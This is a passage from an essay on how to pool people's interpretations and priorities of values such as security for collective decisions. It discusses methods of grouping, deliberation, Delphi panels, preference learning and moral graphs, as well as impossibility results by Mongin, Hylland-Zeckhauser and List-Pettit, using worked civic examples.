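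The same calculation shows a problem with weighting by priorities. Georgia gives religiosity a priority of 0.94, so its weight in the religiosity cells is 1/0.06², or about 278. Poland, with a priority of 0.80, has a weight of 25. Georgia alone has about half of the total weight of the 18 countries. Without the weights, the mean rating of divorce for religiosity would be −0.15 instead of −0.35. As one member's priority for a value approaches 1, their weight grows without limit and the group's interpretation of that value approaches theirs, even though the method is meant to protect people from unrepresentative agreements.

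### Do the groups represent people better?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher individual utilities than with the single pooled results at p = 1 and p = ∞. As before, utility falls with a person's squared distance from the group's matrix and is at most 0.

Some improvement was inevitable. Splitting a group can't lower its members' best total utility, because each part can keep the old matrix. If each person forms their own group, everyone scores 0 even though nobody has agreed with anyone else. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that the groups are real camps rather than arbitrary divisions of a population whose views vary gradually.

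The comparison also favours the new method, because the method maximises total utility within each group and the study judges the results by utility. Even with everyone in a single group, its total utility must be at least as high as that of the results at p = 1 and p = ∞, which minimise other distances. Comparing eight groups with one group under the same method shows what grouping adds. For priorities, the improvement is clear, and the range of utilities becomes much narrower. For links, more people have high utilities with eight groups, but the range is similar to that with one group. Some people therefore still have an interpretation that fits them badly, and a right to refuse matters most for them.

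The tolerances are another weakness. They are based on quartiles, which measure how far apart people are relative to one another, so the method would produce groups even in a town with trivial disagreements. If two towns had the same pattern of views, but all the differences in ratings were ten times larger in the second, the quartiles would be ten times larger too. The method would then divide both towns in the same way, although the first might not need dividing. The number of groups depends largely on which quartile the researchers choose.

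Other tests would be more informative. Researchers could form groups using people's ratings of half of the actions, and see whether each group's pooled ratings predict its members' ratings of the other half better than the overall mean does. They could check whether the members of each group seem to share one answer key. Most directly, they could show people their group's matrix and ask whether they accept it. Their answers would also show what tolerances people have, and whether they care equally about every rating. Ben, for example, might accept large differences over street lighting but none over guns.

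### Splitting the value instead

A council can sometimes avoid several interpretations by replacing a vague value with more precisely named ones. For the gun debate, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose splitting "security" into personal and public security. The result depends on how people rate licensing for each.

Suppose that Ana had been thinking only of public security and Ben only of personal security. Once they see both names, they agree that licensing rates +0.8 for public security and −0.6 for personal security. They no longer disagree about any link. But if w is the share of a person's concern for security that goes to public security, licensing scores

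0.8w − 0.6(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.6

which is positive only if w is above about 0.43. If Ana's share is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.2, their scores are +0.38 and −0.32. They still oppose each other, but now over priorities.

The dispute can disappear if an action doesn't promote one of the new values while demoting another. Suppose Ana rates street lighting +0.6 for security because she is thinking of crime, and Ben rates it 0 because he is thinking of national defence. Once security is split into protection from crime and national defence, both would probably rate the lighting +0.6 for the first and 0 for the second. No choice of weights makes the total negative, so neither has a reason based on security to oppose the lights. They may still disagree about how much to spend on them.

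Splitting "security" doesn't help if Ana thinks licensing also makes individuals safer, while Ben thinks it leaves them defenceless. They will then disagree about "personal security" just as they did about "security".

Splitting a value also creates more work. With fifty proposals, each additional value means fifty more questions per person. Splitting can also produce empty agreement. A council could always define "security as Ana understands it" and "security as Ben understands it", and everyone would then agree on the links by definition, but this would only rename the two interpretations. A split is more convincing if Ana and Ben can independently rate new actions for both values and reach similar numbers.

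### One law for several groups

The main objection to keeping several interpretations is that many decisions apply to everyone. A town can record two views of what security requires, but it needs a single rule on gun licences. Ben's right to refuse a pooled interpretation doesn't give him a veto over the law. If it did, anyone who liked the existing rules could block change by claiming that no interpretation was close enough to theirs.

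Combining the groups' matrices afterwards doesn't solve the problem. If the council takes each group's plain mean and weights the groups by size, it gets the mean of the whole town, as if it had never formed groups. If it weights all groups equally, a group of one counts as much as a group of hundreds, which would be indefensible with the 45 Dutch groups. If it follows the largest group, it returns to majority rule, except that the largest group may contain much less than half the town.

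For some decisions, different areas can have different policies. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this for the Dutch municipality, provided that some areas have a large majority from one group. If 60 per cent of every district shares Ana's view, local decisions will match a town-wide one, and 40 per cent of residents will still live under a rule they reject. If each camp makes up 90 per cent of its own district, only 10 per cent of residents will. The researchers don't test whether the Dutch groups live in different places. The policy's effects must also stay local, which is more plausible for police patrols than for guns that people can carry into the next district.

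Where one decision must cover everyone, the groups can bargain. Suppose 60 per cent of residents rate patrols +0.8 and cameras −0.2 for security, and the other 40 per cent rate them the other way round. The median would match the larger group's ratings, so the council would fund patrols and reject cameras. Representatives of the groups could instead agree to fund both, which each group rates +0.6 in total. The mean would also favour both measures, so bargaining improves on majority rule here but not on every kind of pooling. Bargaining is harder over a single measure such as gun licensing, but the groups might still agree on exceptions. If Ben's group worries mainly about remote farms, a simpler licence for farmers might satisfy it. To think of this, the negotiators would need to know the group's reasons as well as its rating.

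A council can also make one decision and publish the disagreement behind it. A useful publication should include each group's size, its ratings, and how much its members still differ. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues mention targeted electoral campaigns as another possible use of the groups, although a party might then promise each group something different. Publishing the disagreement prevents officials from presenting +0.1 as the town's view of licensing, though it doesn't settle what the council should do. If officials approve the measure, they have to explain to Ben's half of the town why they acted on Ana's interpretation of security.

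## Agreeing on what the value means before counting

Officials would have less to explain to Ben if he and Ana had agreed on what "security" means before giving their ratings. People who use a word differently are answering different questions, and the average of their answers may answer neither. If one person says a village is 5 away and another says 8, they may agree, because 5 miles is about 8 kilometres, but the average, 6.5, is wrong in both units. Similarly, if Ana rates licensing for its effect on public safety and Ben for its effect on his ability to defend himself, their average of +0.1 describes neither effect.

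Different meanings also make priorities hard to compare. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, point out that two people can both put security first while caring about opposite things. With Ana and Ben's shared weights and average ratings, security adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the score for licensing, and freedom subtracts 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. The total is −0.095, so licensing fails, mainly because of freedom, the value they both care about less. This total is also the average of their individual scores, so it could be a fair compromise. But the explanation is false for both of them, because Ana thinks the gain in security easily outweighs the loss of freedom, and Ben's main objection is that licensing makes him less secure.

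### Personal and universal judgements

Abia Alonso and colleagues distinguish personal judgements, where each person has their own links between actions and values, from universal judgements, where everyone shares one set of links and only priorities vary. Universal judgements would spare each resident hundreds of ratings and leave only a few questions about priorities. Residents' priorities would also be comparable, because each value would be linked to the same actions for everyone. But the shared links may leave out what some residents think.

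Abia and colleagues recommend personal judgements when people differ slightly over what the value means, as in a city with a lot of crime where preliminary surveys show that residents have similar views of security. They recommend universal judgements at both extremes, such as road traffic, where almost everyone supposedly links security to the risk of an accident, and gun policy, where people link security to things too different to pool.

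For roads, researchers assume that people already agree on what the value means, and they can check this by asking a sample of drivers. They know that people don't agree in the case of guns, so somebody has to bring about an agreement.

Abia and colleagues also suggest that researchers set a limit on how much interpretations of a value may vary, and pool only the values that stay within it. If a council applied a limit of 0.25 to single ratings, it could pool Ana's and Ben's ratings of patrols for security (variance 0.0025) but not their ratings of licensing (variance 0.49). Leaving security out of a decision about guns would remove most of what the dispute is about, so it seems better to use the limit to choose which links people should discuss.

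### Discussion

The political philosopher Christian List, in *Two Concepts of Agreement* (2002), distinguishes agreeing on an answer from agreeing on what the question is, which he calls meta-agreement. In his account, discussion could produce meta-agreement in three steps. People first settle on one dimension for thinking about the issue, such as how strictly the state should control guns. They then agree on where each option lies along it. Finally, each person forms single-peaked preferences along that dimension. When preferences are single-peaked, people also can't gain by exaggerating their views if the group takes the median.

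Majority preferences can't form a cycle if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line. Without that condition, they can. Suppose one resident ranks patrols first, then lighting, then cameras. A second ranks lighting first, then cameras, then patrols, and a third ranks cameras first, then patrols, then lighting. Two of the three prefer patrols to lighting, two prefer lighting to cameras, and two prefer cameras to patrols, so every option loses to another.

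List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect using data from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in moderated groups, question experts and then answer again. For each poll, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share tended to rise after discussion, and rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so the change wasn't just a side effect of growing consensus.

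This is good evidence that discussion can give people's preferences a common structure, but it doesn't show that people agree about links. Suppose the options are strict licensing, light licensing and none. Ana thinks security is best served by strict licensing, then light, then none, and Ben thinks the reverse. Both rankings fit the same line, even though Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of options. Discussion also had a smaller effect on prominent issues, so it may help less in a dispute about guns. Researchers would need to collect link judgements before and after discussion to find out whether it brings interpretations closer.

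Ottonelli and Porello (2013) raise a different objection in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-agreement*, arguing that List's account requires conditions so demanding that they leave little room for pluralism. Reducing security to a single dimension would indeed exclude anyone who thinks it has several.

Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons. Abia and colleagues mention groupthink, where pressure for unanimity silences dissenters, and group polarisation, where discussion moves people towards more extreme positions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports polarisation in an experiment with separate groups of liberals and conservatives in Colorado. After participants discussed political issues with like-minded people, their opinions were more extreme and less varied, even when given anonymously. If Ana's and Ben's supporters met separately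 to define security, each side might agree firmly on a definition but end up further from the other side.

Deliberative polls reduce these risks by mixing people at random, using moderators and letting participants give final answers privately without needing to reach a consensus. These safeguards cost money, though Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a council with few resources could convene a citizen panel to draft shared values instead of running expensive surveys. The panel's members might understand security in the same way, but other residents wouldn't have heard the discussion. The council could test the panel's definition by giving it to a new random sample and checking whether their ratings are closer to each other than those of people who saw only the word "security".

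### Anonymous questionnaires in rounds

The Delphi method lets people exchange reasons without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Members of a panel, usually experts, answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the members may revise their answers. After several rounds, the organisers report a combined result, often the median.

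In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or change one's mind without embarrassment. But members still see what the others think, and some may move towards the middle just because it is the middle. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that members have understood one another, so the organisers can ask everyone who changes an answer which reason persuaded them.

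Studies of accuracy are more encouraging. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi panels with other ways of pooling judgements. The panels did better than a simple combination of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

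These results apply to questions whose answers researchers can check. They support using the method for the factual part of a link judgement, such as how licensing affects burglary or accidental shootings, but they don't show that it works for deciding whether being armed is part of what security means. The first round might still be useful for that question. If several members mention remote farms, the organisers can ask about farms and towns separately in the next round and find out whether the disagreement was about context.

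### Learning one meaning from many comparisons

A third approach doesn't require people to talk or exchange reasons. Researchers ask many people which of two options serves a value better, and a program looks for one set of scores that fits the answers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, use the formula

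y = e^A(x) / (e^A(x) + e^A(z))

where A(x) and A(z) are the scores of options x and z for the value, and y is the strength of the preference for x, from 0 to 1. If patrols score 0.8 for security and cameras 0.2, y is about 0.65. The program adjusts its scores until the strengths they predict are as close as possible to the ones people gave.

The strengths matter because a ranking can't show whether a gain on one value makes up for a loss on another. In the researchers' example, a driver can take a city route that scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a motorway that scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The motorway scores higher overall because its advantage on sustainability outweighs its disadvantage on efficiency, even though efficiency counts for more.

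Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone understands each value in a similar way, but they acknowledge that this may be false. Fairness, for example, could mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. They think the assumption is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where people may broadly agree on what autonomy requires.

Two simulations tested the method against known scores. In one, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's, and the program learned from 7,000 comparisons of routes. It recovered the scores almost perfectly, because each value depended directly on one feature of a road, such as fuel use. In the other, firefighters chose between actions such as evacuating people and containing a fire. The values were professionalism and proximity, which here means trying to save lives at all costs. The program learned these scores less accurately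 from 10,000 comparisons, because the same action could be professional in one situation and reckless in another.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* adds groups with different priorities. Each simulated person says which course of action better serves a particular value and which one they prefer overall. The program uses the first kind of answer to learn one shared meaning for each value. It uses the second to assign each person to the group whose priorities best predict their preferences, then re-estimates each group's priorities and repeats both steps. The table shows how often the learned meanings matched the simulated people's comparisons on new examples, averaged over ten runs.

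| Task and value | Earlier method by the same team | Method by other researchers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting: professionalism | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| Firefighting: proximity | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| Driving: achievement | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Driving: safety | 68% | 75% | 88% |
| Driving: comfort | 63% | 65% | 75% |

The new method was the most accurate for every value, although it still got a quarter of the comparisons for comfort wrong. The priorities it learned for each group matched about 97 per cent of people's overall preferences in the firefighting task and 91 per cent in the driving task. The 15 simulated firefighters had five different sets of priorities, and the method found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two. The 28 simulated people in the driving task had 14 sets of priorities, but the method found only four to six groups.

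All these simulated people shared one meaning for each value by design. The results show that the method can find a shared meaning where one exists, but not that real people share one. If half the people asked think licensing is better for security than patrols and half think the reverse, no ranking can match more than half of their answers to that question. An average can also hide a minority's disagreement. If 90 per cent of people agree on every comparison and the others reverse them all, the majority's ranking matches 90 per cent of answers overall and none of the minority's. Researchers who use real answers should report the match for each person as well as the average.

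*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses 3,492 real choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. But the travellers didn't say what they meant by comfort, efficiency or low cost. The researchers decided that a route was more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. The program matched these definitions perfectly, which shows only that it could learn the researchers' rules.

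With a single set of priorities, the program predicted 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices by giving almost all the weight to comfort. The researchers suspect that this was partly because their definition didn't settle which route was more comfortable when one had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. In those cases, which made up 28 per cent of the total, the program could have scored whichever route people tended to choose as the more comfortable one. If so, "comfort" partly came to mean "what travellers prefer", and the method failed to separate meaning from priorities.

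Allowing three groups raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that cared about time, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. This makes the groups more believable, because the program had no information about why people were travelling.

### Spelling out values and comparing their wisdom

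Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to describe their values concretely instead of rating actions under a shared word. They wanted to find values that could guide a chatbot's advice. They reject averaging because people's values suit the different situations they live in, and because people learn better values over time. An average would discard both what people know about their own situations and the best of what some people have learned.

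The researchers recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when responding. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asked about important choices they had made and what they had considered. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, leaving out considerations that were only a means to something else.

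The cards can separate different meanings of the same word. The researchers give three possible cards for honesty. One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another is about how a listener might misinterpret one's words, and the third is about whether speaking feels true to oneself. Two people who both say they value honesty can compare their cards to see whether they mean the same thing.

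Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in a given situation. Here, one value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that situation, either because the first captures what really mattered about the second or because the first balances the second with other concerns. The result is a "moral graph", a network in which each link runs from one value to a wiser one for a particular situation.

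Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers hadn't decided in advance who counted as an expert.

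These figures are impressive for such divisive questions, and they suggest that people can accept a result that ranks someone else's value above their own. But people may feel represented because the interviewer listened carefully and described them sympathetically, regardless of what happens to their card afterwards. A better test would be to ask them again after they have seen the graph lead to a decision they dislike.

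The experiment also leaves much of the problem of links unsolved, because a card describes what to look for but doesn't rate any action. Ana and Ben could share a card about making sure that neighbours can get help quickly and still disagree about whether licensing does that. Advice also differs from law, since a chatbot can use one value for a religious teenager and another for a married couple, while a town needs one licensing rule. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their approach is poorly suited to situations that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses power. The graph also still depends on counting, since participants vote on which values are wiser, and even their considered agreement might be incorrect.

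### Who writes the definition

Each of these methods gives somebody influence over the shared meaning. In a deliberative poll, the writers of the briefing materials have that influence. Delphi organisers choose how to summarise people's reasons, the train researchers defined comfort themselves, and a language model wrote the values cards.

This influence can distort priorities as well as links. Suppose the council adopts Ana's ratings officially and asks Ben only for his priorities. Under those ratings, licensing scores well unless security has a weight below 0.2. Ben actually gives security a weight of 0.7, but to register his opposition he must claim a weight below 0.2. The council would then report that Ben hardly values security, even though he is worried about his safety.

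Pooling personal judgements doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because somebody still chooses the list of values, words the questions and picks the pooling rule. People can at least read a written definition and object to a particular phrase, which is harder with a pooled rating of +0.1. The council could have people from both sides draft the definition together, publish the proposals they rejected, and let residents say that it doesn't cover what they mean. If many of Ben's supporters say so, the council shouldn't treat their priorities as comparable with Ana's.

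Abia Alonso and colleagues warn that universal judgements may also lose moral nuance. A council can limit this loss by defining a value for one kind of decision at a time. For roads, it can define security as a low risk of accidents, which doesn't commit anyone to a view about guns. People can also agree on how patrols and street lighting affect security while leaving gun licensing undecided.

For licensing itself, the loss may be unavoidable. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that the people who use them will always dispute their proper use. Security may be one of these. Agreeing on its definition would then be as hard as agreeing on the law. If the definition leaves out defending oneself with a gun, Ben loses most of his argument before anyone asks about his priorities, and if it treats self-defence as the main part of security,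 Ana loses most of hers.

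## When pooled judgements lead to decisions people reject

If residents can't agree on a definition, the council may go back to pooling their ratings and priorities and use the results to score each measure. The pooled score can be negative even for a measure that every resident supports.

### An action that everyone supports

In a constructed example, a town is considering closing its high street to cars, and the only values that bear on the decision are safety and trade. Ana, who cares only about safety here, thinks the closure will prevent accidents but ruin the shops. Ben, who cares only about trade here, thinks shoppers will spend more in a street without cars, but drivers will speed through the side streets and cause more accidents.

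| | Rating for safety | Rating for trade | Priority of safety | Priority of trade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Ben | −1 | +0.8 | 0 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Mean | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Both residents strongly favour the closure, yet the pooled score counts against it. Ana's pessimistic view of trade does not affect her own decision, but the mean gives it as much weight as Ben's view. The same happens with Ben's view of safety.

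The size of the error has a simple formula. If the council takes the mean of everyone's ratings and the mean of everyone's priorities, then

average of individual scores − pooled score = Σᵥ cov(wᵥ, xᵥ)

where cov(wᵥ, xᵥ) is the covariance between people's priorities for value v and their ratings of the action for it. It is positive when those who care more about the value also rate the action higher for it. In the example it is 0.45 for each value, which accounts for the whole gap between +0.8 and −0.1. If everyone has the same priorities, or everyone has the same links, the covariances are zero and the problem disappears.

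Pooling can also lead the council to adopt a measure that nobody wants. If every sign in the ratings is reversed, Ana and Ben each score the closure −0.8, but the pooled score is +0.1.

Using the median instead of the mean can make the mismatch worse. Suppose there are three residents and three values. Each resident cares about a different value, and rates the closure +0.8 for that value and −1 for the other two. All three support the closure with a score of +0.8. But the median rating is −1 for every value, so the pooled score is −1, the lowest possible, whatever priorities the council uses.

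### Pooling beliefs and desires

Economists had already met this problem when they tried to combine people's beliefs with their desires. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that if a group pools its members' probabilities by one rule and their desires by another, it can't always respect unanimous preferences unless one member's beliefs always prevail.

Suppose Ana wants a playground on an empty plot and Ben wants a car park. Ana expects the next census to show more children in the town, and Ben expects it to show fewer. Plan A is to build a playground if the number of children rises and a car park if it falls. Plan B is the reverse. Both prefer plan A because each expects it to produce what they want.

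Now let p be the group's probability that the number rises, and let u be how much more the group wants the playground than the car park. The expected advantage of plan A over plan B is

(2p − 1) × u

This is positive only if p is above ½ and u is above zero, or if p is below ½ and u is below zero. The group therefore agrees with Ana and Ben only if it sides with Ana about both the census and the plot, or with Ben about both. If it averages equal and opposite views, it is indifferent between the two plans, even though its members are not.

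The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a more general theorem in 1995 and restated it informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). The theorem assumes that each person ranks actions by expected utility, weighting how much they want each outcome by how likely they think it is. The group must also rank actions by expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one set of desires. It must prefer one action to another whenever everybody does, a condition economists call the weak Pareto principle. The technical conditions are that people's beliefs and desires really differ and that any event can be divided into less probable ones.

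Under these assumptions, either the group's probabilities or its desires must be exactly those of one member. If the group must also follow anyone who has a preference when everybody else is indifferent, no group ranking is possible. Mongin assumes only that the group ends up with one set of beliefs and one set of desires, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that it pools the two separately.

A weighted score has the same structure as an expected utility, since both multiply pairs of numbers and add the results. Links resemble beliefs, at least where they concern an action's effects, and priorities resemble desires. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a town that rates a few measures for two values, because it requires a very rich set of possible actions. But it makes it unlikely that a more sophisticated average would solve the problem if the council still pools links and priorities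 separately.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

One of the conditions has to be dropped, and according to Mongin, most writers would drop respect for unanimity rather than the group's own rationality. He offers a reason for this choice that doesn't depend on the theorem.

Mongin imagines a poor country, L, that might build a bridge to T, a rich neighbour that has modernised quickly at the expense of its traditions. Some people in L want the bridge because they expect goods and visitors from T to sweep away L's way of life, which they consider backward. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect T's businesses to ignore so small a country, so that it will add a little convenience without changing how they live. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree. Mongin thinks it shouldn't base its case on their agreement,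 which he calls spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

He argues that an outside observer needs reasons for a judgement, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, so when those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for choosing between them.

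We can check how well this applies to Ana and Ben, who contradict each other about both safety and trade. If, for each value, one of them is exactly right, there are four possibilities.

| Right about safety | Right about trade | Result for Ana | Result for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | +0.8 | −1 |
| Ana | Ben | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Ben | Ana | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | Ben | −1 | +0.8 |

Closing the street gives both Ana and Ben what they want in only one of the four cases. If the council thinks all four are equally likely, the expected result for each of them is −0.1, which is the same as the pooled score. The pooled score is therefore a sensible estimate for a council that trusts Ana and Ben equally on both subjects.

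But Ben may run a shop, and Ana may have studied accident records. If each has more than about a 56 per cent chance of being right about the value they care about, the expected result is positive for both, and the council should close the street. The weighting that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use, which gives people more influence over the values they put first, would also favour the closure. The wisdom of this weighting depends on whether people who care about a value also know more about it.

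Mongin's argument doesn't give the council a reason to keep the street open either. He says that spurious unanimity commits the observer neither to the shared preference nor to its opposite. He also separates preferences from decisions. He thinks agreement for conflicting reasons is probably a difficulty for the principle that political decisions should come from the people, but not a serious enough one to call the principle into question. So if Ana and Ben vote to close the street, the council has a democratic reason to close it, and a score of −0.1 is a poor reason to overrule them. Their disagreement does justify telling each of them what the other expects, and perhaps closing the street for a trial month to count accidents and sales. A trial would help less if they disagreed about what safety means.

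One might respect unanimity only where people also agree on the underlying reasons. Mongin finds that this restriction escapes the theorem, but it doesn't satisfy him, because people can agree on a probability and be jointly misled. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back without showing it to anyone. An observer asks each of them privately whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely even (0 or 2) or odd. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Yet if one ball in ten is white, each of them gives "even" a probability of 0.1, so any average of their answers is also 0.1.

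Residents who base their ratings on different private information could be in the same position. In the urn example, the two people would correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's answers. This is an advantage of exchanging judgements before pooling them.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Similar conflicts arise when people vote yes or no instead of giving numbers. Suppose three councillors agree that the town should install cameras if and only if cameras promote security and do not demote privacy.

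| | Do cameras promote security? | Do they leave privacy intact? | Should the town install them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | No |
| Jack | No | Yes | No |
| Kim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each councillor's are consistent. Each reason for the cameras has a two-to-one majority, but only Kim accepts both, so the other two councillors vote against installing them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

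In a harsher example of theirs, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority of two to one accepts each condition. If they settle the matter by voting on each condition instead, they'll lose a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep.

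List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns people's judgements on a list of connected statements into group judgements. The list must include at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They require the group to accept each statement or its negation (completeness), never to accept both (consistency), and to accept any statement on the list that follows from others it has accepted (deductive closure).

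The rule must meet three more conditions. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of people's judgements, provided that each person's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who holds which judgements. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on a statement to depend only on people's verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement. List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

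The camera vote proves the result for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many people accept it. Two councillors accept that cameras promote security, two accept that cameras leave privacy intact, and two deny that both statements are true. If two votes are enough for the group to accept a statement, it accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the group does not accept the denial, so completeness requires it to accept that both statements are true. It must then accept that cameras promote security, which contradicts the assumption that two votes are not enough.

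Any way out gives up one of the requirements. A group could let one person decide, which violates anonymity, or leave some questions open, which violates completeness. It could also hope that the troublesome combinations of judgements don't occur. These combinations can't occur if an odd number of people can line up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. Majority voting then always returns the judgements of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is. The councillors can't form such a line, because the votes on security and privacy would put Kim in the middle, but the vote on the cameras, which only she wants, would put her at one end.

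List and Pettit's most practical suggestion is to give up systematicity by voting on some statements and deriving the rest. A council that pools ratings and priorities and then calculates a score does something similar, because it never asks people about the decision itself. Its decisions therefore always match its stated reasons, but residents may reject those decisions.

Systematicity is the most demanding of the conditions, but Mongin (2005), in *Factoring Out the Impossibility of Logical Aggregation*, shows that even a much weaker condition of independence leads to dictatorship if the group must also accept whatever everyone accepts. In a later version of the argument, Mongin (2008) attributes the dictatorship to this requirement of unanimity and compares the result to spurious unanimity. For example, the three workers all vote against the sacrifice, but each does so for a different reason,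 which the other two reject.

### Which vote should the council follow?

Voting on the reasons gives the council a justification it can publish and apply again. If it votes only on the conclusion, it can tell residents that two councillors opposed the cameras, but it can't give a reason a majority accepts. The council could also keep the majority's "no" and reverse one of its reasons. But security and privacy both won by two votes to one, so the council can't tell from the votes which one to reverse.

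Neither voting on the reasons nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose both questions have right answers, and each councillor independently gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. If cameras do promote security and leave privacy intact, a councillor will recognise both facts only 49 per cent of the time. The three councillors would then approve the cameras in about 61 per cent of cases by voting on the reasons, and in about 49 per cent by voting on the conclusion. If only one of the statements is true, they should reject the cameras, and would do so in about 83 per cent of cases by voting on the reasons and 89 per cent by voting on the conclusion.

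Voting on the reasons also gives people a motive to misreport their views. Ines opposes the cameras, but the council will install them if she answers honestly. If she instead votes against the statement that cameras promote security, it loses by two votes to one and the council does not install the cameras.

Pooling values raises a further difficulty, because residents with different priorities don't share a rule that connects the reasons to the conclusion, as the councillors do. Ana would close the high street for safety even if it ruined every shop. She could agree with Ben on every link between actions and values and still reject his conclusion, so voting on the reasons also means settling priorities that people may not share.

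### Choosing values by the decisions they produce

Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest choosing the pooled value system that leads to decisions as close as possible to those implied by people's own value systems. They call this principle minimal decision divergence. In a participatory budget, for example, each resident's value system implies a set of projects to fund, and the pooled system should lead to a set as similar as possible to all of these.

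They present this as a plan for future work, and warn that a method built for one kind of decision will need investment and may be too demanding to compute. An earlier master's dissertation, Abia Alonso (2025), tests a simpler version that compares scores rather than decisions. It assumes that everyone shares the same links, and looks for the priorities that minimise

U = ( Σᵢ Σₐ |Sᵢ(a) − S(a)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

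where Sᵢ(a) is person i's score for action a and S(a) is the pooled score. The full version also adds a term for not performing each action. The dissertation compares this with the usual method, which minimises the differences between people's priorities and ignores the actions.

In one example, three people judge commuting by private car. One cares only about freedom and scores driving +1. The other two care only about the environment and only about transport efficiency, respectively, and both score it −1. With p = 1, the method matches the majority by giving freedom a priority of zero. With p = ∞, it gives freedom a priority of 0.5, so the pooled score is 0, halfway between the extremes. With p = 2, it gives each value a priority of one third, the same as the plain average. Abia Alonso proves that the two methods always agree at p = 2.

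At other settings the two methods often disagree. In simulations using random numbers for ten people and ten values, they never ranked the values in the same order at p = 1, and did so in three of ten runs at p = ∞. The choice of method therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the new method is better, because the simulations compared priorities and didn't test whether the resulting decisions were closer to the ones people would have made for themselves.

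The dissertation also claims that for any p above 1 there is only one best set of priorities. This is false when there are few actions, as its European example shows. Abia Alonso applied the method to 36 countries, with four values and two actions, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples. The table shows the priorities he reports for p = ∞ and another set that produces the same two scores.

| | Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Score for divorce | Score for parenthood |
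|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Equally good | 0.354 | 0.197 | 0.241 | 0.208 | +0.22 | −0.07 |

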